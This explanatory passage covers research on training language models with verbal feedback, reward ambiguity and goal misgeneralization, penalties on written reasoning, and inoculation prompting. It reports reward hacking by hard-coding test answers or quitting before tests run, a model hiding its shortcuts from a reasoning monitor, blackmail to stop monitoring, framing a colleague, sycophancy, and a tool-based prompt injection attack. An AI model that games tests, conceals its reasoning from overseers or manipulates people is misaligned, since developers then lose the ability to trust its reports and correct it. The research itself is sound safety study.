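Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested two ways of doing this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A much larger Qwen model criticised each attempt, and the learner tried again. Self-distillation makes the learner more likely to produce its successful revisions as first attempts, without the critique. The prediction method also trains the learner to predict each critique before receiving it.

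Self-distillation needs a suitable baseline, which is the amount subtracted from each reward. Suppose 20% of the learner's first attempts are correct, and all of its revisions are correct after it reads a critique. If the program subtracts the average reward of the revisions, each one counts as 1 − 1 = 0 and the learner learns nothing from them. Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first attempts, so each correct revision counts as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

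The table shows how often the learner's first attempt was right after training. In the third column of figures, it received critiques before revising, but trained on both attempts with ordinary rewards:

| Task | Untrained | Rewards only | Critiques, ordinary rewards | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
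| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains are very large on puzzles and small on mathematics. On three of the four tasks, critiques made no difference to first attempts unless the training method used them directly.

Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both tasks they tried (Knights and Knaves, and MATH-500), so the content of the critiques mattered. Some of that content presumably reflects the larger model's greater ability, which makes the method partly distillation from a stronger teacher.

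### Words and scores from the same judge

A fairer test gives both learners the same judge. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-nano critique and score each answer. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B learned from the scores with GRPO, and another learned from the critiques.

The second copy learned to write answers that would receive a given critique. Each training example put the critique first, then the problem, then the answer. Given "correct and clear" before a new problem, the model should write an answer that fits this description. In effect, it multiplies the probability of each answer by the probability that the answer would receive that critique. Suppose it writes a short solution 30% of the time and a long one 70% of the time, and the judge calls 60% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones "correct and clear".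 The products are 0.18 and 0.14, so a model asked for a "correct and clear" solution should write a short one 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14) = 56% of the time.

After further practice with fresh critiques, this model averaged 38.7% on five mathematics tests, essentially tied with GRPO at 38.4% and above the untrained model at 27.0%. This shows that words can replace scores as the training signal, but not that their extra detail helped. The team still used scores to pick out the positive critiques, and it chose the first training examples by whether the answers were correct.

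The model followed the critiques literally. It scored 17.1% on MATH-500 when asked for an answer that would count as incoherent and incomplete, compared with 68.5% for a positive request. Critiques that praised short answers made its solutions shorter and shorter and made training unstable, so the team removed comments about length.

STRIDE, by contrast, found an advantage for feedback in words. It trains one model to solve problems and another to check each step and explain any mistake. When a solution fails, the solver restarts from the first faulty step and from each earlier one, and can see the checker's comments. The only reward is for a correct final answer. On the same five mathematics tests, STRIDE averaged 51.1% with the Qwen model and 36.0% with the Llama model, while TANGO, which uses step scores, averaged 46.1% and 33.5%. The two methods' checkers were about equally accurate,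 so the difference came from how the solver used their output.

The team then removed parts of the method and measured the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500:

| Restarts | Comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.6% |
| From the faulty step | No | 74.8% |
| From the faulty step | Yes | 78.5% |
| From the faulty step and all earlier ones | No | 79.1% |
| From the faulty step and all earlier ones | Yes | 84.6% |

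The comments added 3.7 points with a single restart and 5.5 with the extra restarts. The extra restarts added 4.3 points without comments and 6.1 with them. Words therefore seem to help, but they account for only part of the improvement over plain rewards. Adding step scores to the full method lowered its accuracy to 82.6%. The five-test averages are also less precise than they look, because two of the tests have only 30 problems each and Zhang and colleagues took the Qwen results for the other methods from earlier work.

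Explanations can improve the model that gives rewards as well as the model that learns from them. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for edited images on 200,000 examples. It scored 79.2% on a test of its judgements when trained on preferences alone, and 85.1% when written explanations were added. Adding plain descriptions of the images instead gave 82.3%, about half of the gain. When the researchers shuffled the explanations among the images, the score fell to 68.3%, worse than with no text at all.

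### Learning the language first

Verbal feedback works only if the learner already understands it. The correction "step 3 should divide by 2, not 4" is meaningless to a network with random weights, but "wrong" can be given as a number that the training rule can use. Luo and colleagues say their method relies on what the model learned about language in pretraining.

Turing saw the same difficulty and proposed using rewards to train a machine to obey orders in some language, then giving it orders through his "unemotional" channels. Language models instead get most of their language from pretraining, before developers add rewards, which avoids the slowest part of Turing's plan. His machine could have worked with a simple symbolic language, but its teacher could then have explained only what that language could express.

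A learner that understands words can also believe false ones. Turing's imagined machine took everything its teacher said to be true, so it would follow a mistaken correction as readily as a good one. Tayal and colleagues warn that language models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, and that there are no formal guarantees about when verbal feedback helps. A plain reward can also be wrong, but it cannot contain an instruction, as words can. Tayal and colleagues cite an attack that hid instructions in the tools an AI agent uses and succeeded 96.7% of the time against GPT-4o.

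STRIDE limits the damage from false comments by keeping the reward for the final answer. If one leads every new attempt to a wrong answer, all the attempts earn the same reward and the solver learns nothing from them.

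## What rewards leave undetermined

If two rules of behaviour earn the same rewards throughout training, the pupil has no basis in the rewards for preferring one, even if the teacher cares a great deal about the difference. There are usually many such rules. T two-valued rewards carry at most T bits, because they can arrive in at most 2^T different sequences. Suppose a teacher wants a pupil to learn one rule for answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions, out of 2^1,000 possible rules, and gives 20 rewards. If the pupil's starting point and random choices are fixed, only about a million sequences of rewards are possible, so at least one of them fits 2^980 or more of the rules. The pupil's starting point then determines which of these rules it follows.

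### Two rules for handling parcels

A teacher might train a machine to handle fragile parcels gently by giving it a reward of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. During training, every parcel with a "fragile" sticker happens to weigh less than 2 kg, and every parcel without one weighs more. The teacher wants the machine to go by the sticker, but a machine that goes by weight earns the same rewards. The two rules give different answers only for heavy parcels with a sticker and light parcels without one, which never appeared in training.

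The policy gradient rule shows how the starting point settles the matter. Let x₁ be 1 if the parcel has a sticker and −1 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if it is light and −1 if it is heavy. The total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ sets the probability p that the machine handles the parcel gently (y = 1), through the same formula as in the greenhouse example. After each reward, REINFORCE changes each weight by

α(r − b)(y − p)xⱼ.

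Since x₁ equals x₂ for every training parcel, the two weights always change by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. The table shows three machines after training has raised the sum of their weights to 6:

| Starting weights (sticker, lightness) | Weights after training | Gentle with a light parcel with a sticker | Gentle with a heavy parcel with a sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
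| 1, 0 | 3.5, 2.5 | 99.8% | 73% |
| 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 | 99.8% | 27% |

Feedback on a million more parcels of the same kind would not change the last column, but feedback on heavy parcels with stickers would, because it pushes the two weights in opposite directions.

A learner that reasons with probabilities is in the same position. If it initially considers the sticker rule 1,000 times as likely as the weight rule, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 after any results that both rules predict equally well.

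### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of ambiguity in a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team put it in random places, the trained agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

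The team called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a learner keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what its trainer rewarded. "Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the program wants anything. It can also be unclear which goal best describes the behaviour. A program that runs to the right might be heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and the team needed further tests to show that "move right" was the better description.

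An agent's score can hide the problem. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way did not seek out the coin, yet it got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random. A baseline agent, used to judge how often an agent gets the coin just in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference could be because the trained agent was better at staying alive.

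Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. An agent that always runs to the end would miss the coin in a little under half of those levels, so a loss of less than 1% of its overall reward was enough to make a difference. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to let the cheese appear over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the usual corner.

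*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that including training levels where the intended and wrong goals conflict can fail to prevent the wrong goal if those levels are rare enough. Ordinary training aims for the highest average reward, and a policy with the wrong goal can come very close to that when the goals hardly ever conflict. The paper proposes minimising the largest expected regret instead, where regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on a level where the coin is not in its usual place, and this counts fully however rare such levels are. The paper proves that this kind of training resists the wrong goal, but it still needs some levels in which the goals conflict, so somebody has to think of the conflict or find a way to generate such levels.

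### What the learner brings to the choice

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes. The rewards cannot explain either preference, because the right colour and the right shape always came together during training. The preferences must come from something else about the learner and its training, such as which features its network picks up most easily.

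Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve had one goal, and the other 96 had a second stage of training with another goal. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often.

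Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger, and the agent learned much less about the new one. The parcel machine would do the same. If it first learned to go by stickers alone, with a sticker weight of 6, it would already be right 99.8% of the time when lightness began to appear with the stickers. The weight for lightness would then hardly change, because the factor y − p would nearly always be close to zero. The experiments used small networks in simple mazes, but they show that the order of training can matter as well as its content.

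A learner can also come to value a step towards the reward for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the team reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it could not use the extra keys. This resembles Minsky's secondary reinforcement, in which signals that come before a reward become rewarding themselves.

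### Recovering a goal from behaviour

Watching a well-trained learner would not completely reveal what its trainer rewarded. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. They studied various kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between attempts.

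An observer who sees only perfect behaviour cannot tell whether the trainer doubled every reward or added potential-based shaping rewards, since neither changes the best policy. Comparisons also leave rewards partly undetermined. If a person compares two video clips of equal length, adding 1 to the score of every moment raises both totals equally and changes none of the predicted choices.

Whether such an ambiguity matters depends on how the recovered rewards are used. Doubling them is harmless if the only aim is to find the best policy. The extra point per moment is also harmless if all episodes have the same length, but a learner that can prolong an episode might do so to collect more points. Rewarding the coin and rewarding the end of the level lead to the same behaviour only in the training levels. More observations from those levels would never distinguish the two rewards, but observations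 from one level with the coin in the middle might.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A punishment is ambiguous too, since a learner may avoid it in several ways. Language models usually write out their reasoning before answering, and they sometimes write that they are about to take a shortcut, or reward hack, which earns the reward without doing the task. For instance, a program might detect the test cases and print the expected outputs.

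When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it reported that in one training run it had mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Words to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

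A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time, a shortcut always passes, a pass earns 1 point, and any mention of a shortcut in the reasoning costs 0.8 points:

| Behaviour | Average reward with a penalty on the reasoning | Average reward with a penalty on the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.2 | 0.2 |
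| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The teacher meant to punish shortcuts in both cases, but a punishment acts on whatever produced the punished signal, which in the first case was the mention of a shortcut. A penalty on the solution would have made honesty the best-rewarded behaviour, provided the checker could recognise shortcuts.

In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained of some use as evidence. Turing expected teachers to be largely ignorant of what happened inside their machines. Written reasoning gives developers a partial view inside, which this penalty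 made less reliable.

### Inoculation prompting

Researchers can also keep the rewards the same and change what they tell the model about the task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. In the instructions, they hinted that it could quit the program before any test ran or hard-code the expected answers. In some runs, they also told the model that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating was acceptable for this task. Adding such a statement during training is called inoculation prompting.

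The researchers then looked for bad behaviour unrelated to programming. An automated auditor put each model through 101 scenarios and scored it on eight kinds of misconduct. One further test examined whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and another whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The researchers averaged the ten measures into a single score, with higher scores indicating worse behaviour.

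Each version was run five times. Models that had learned to cheat without the statement allowing it scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than models that had not learned to cheat. Models that had learned to cheat with the statement scored about the same as those that had never learned to. Both groups of cheating models had earned their rewards by cheating, but the bad behaviour spread to other situations only when the instructions had not allowed it. When the instructions included the statement, two rules fit the rewards, roughly "cheat when cheating is rewarded" and "do what the developers permit". The second rule does not explain why models cheated without the statement.

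The result may not hold for every model. Jose and Stastny report that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) found an even sharper effect on the cheating itself in two Qwen models. They cheated nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included the training hint "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly", and almost never without it.

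### How an instruction changes what a model learns

Two teams introduced inoculation prompting in 2025, training models on written examples instead of rewards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model cheated less once the request was removed. With two of the four requests tested, it wrote correct programs more often than before training, although every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so changing the prompt does not by itself explain the benefit.

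*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though often still in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. The usual rule for learning from labels could explain this, because it raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The policy gradient rule contains the same factor.

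Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this habit, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. In most of their experiments, the instructions that worked best were those that most strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour in the model before training.

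Giving the model the same message beforehand may not work. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find weaknesses, and then trained it by reward without the statement in the instructions. After reading the documents, the model spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But after reward training it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had seen neither the documents nor the statement. What a model says about a behaviour can be a poor guide to what it will learn when that behaviour is rewarded. Documents that linked cheating to a particular style of ethical reasoning had the intended effect, perhaps because the model had no earlier association to overcome.

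Inoculation also tends to make the unwanted behaviour conditional rather than remove it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave harmful or hostile answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% without inoculation, but some harmless-looking instructions raised the rate again. Models trained with another inoculation prompt on data that taught them to identify as Hitler never did so by default, but did so about 90% of the time when given the prompt again.

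*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the condition. Without a cue, its model scored 0.21 for misalignment, but a prompt that mentioned a quarantine raised the score to 0.51. Even a prompt that denied the condition often triggered the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the most effective cues put a model into internal states similar to those the training prompt produced. This is only a correlation, from two behaviours in one model family, but it helps explain why a cue need not resemble the training prompt's wording.

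### How well pretraining settles the ambiguity

One reply is that these experiments exaggerate the problem, because pretraining and instructions usually lead a language model to the intended rule. The parcel machine starts with arbitrary weights, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what "fragile" means. If the language model's starting odds favour the sticker rule by 1,000 to 1, the ambiguity in the rewards hardly matters. The inoculation results partly support this reply, since a sentence or two of instruction changed how widely the effects of the same rewards spread.

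For more direct evidence, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them on written examples, without reinforcement learning. It then compared them with the finished models on ethical dilemmas, harmful and harmless requests, a programming task that invited cheating, and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two kinds of model behaved very similarly on all of these. In these models, reward training seems to have left most of the measured behaviour unchanged from what pretraining and examples had already produced.

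That is good evidence that rewards need not change a model's general behavior, but it does not show that the behavior was what the developers intended, since two models can cheat equally often without either behaving as intended. The team does not extend the finding to other developers' models and says it may not hold for later versions of Gemini.

The knowledge from pretraining that helps a model guess the purpose of a task with well-designed rewards can also lead it to a worse rule when the rewards favour cheating. Jose and Stastny think pretraining is the likely source of the link between cheating and malice, which would explain why rewards for cheating on programming problems led to blackmail in an unrelated test. When the researchers fixed the programming tests so that cheating no longer worked, reward training did not have this effect.
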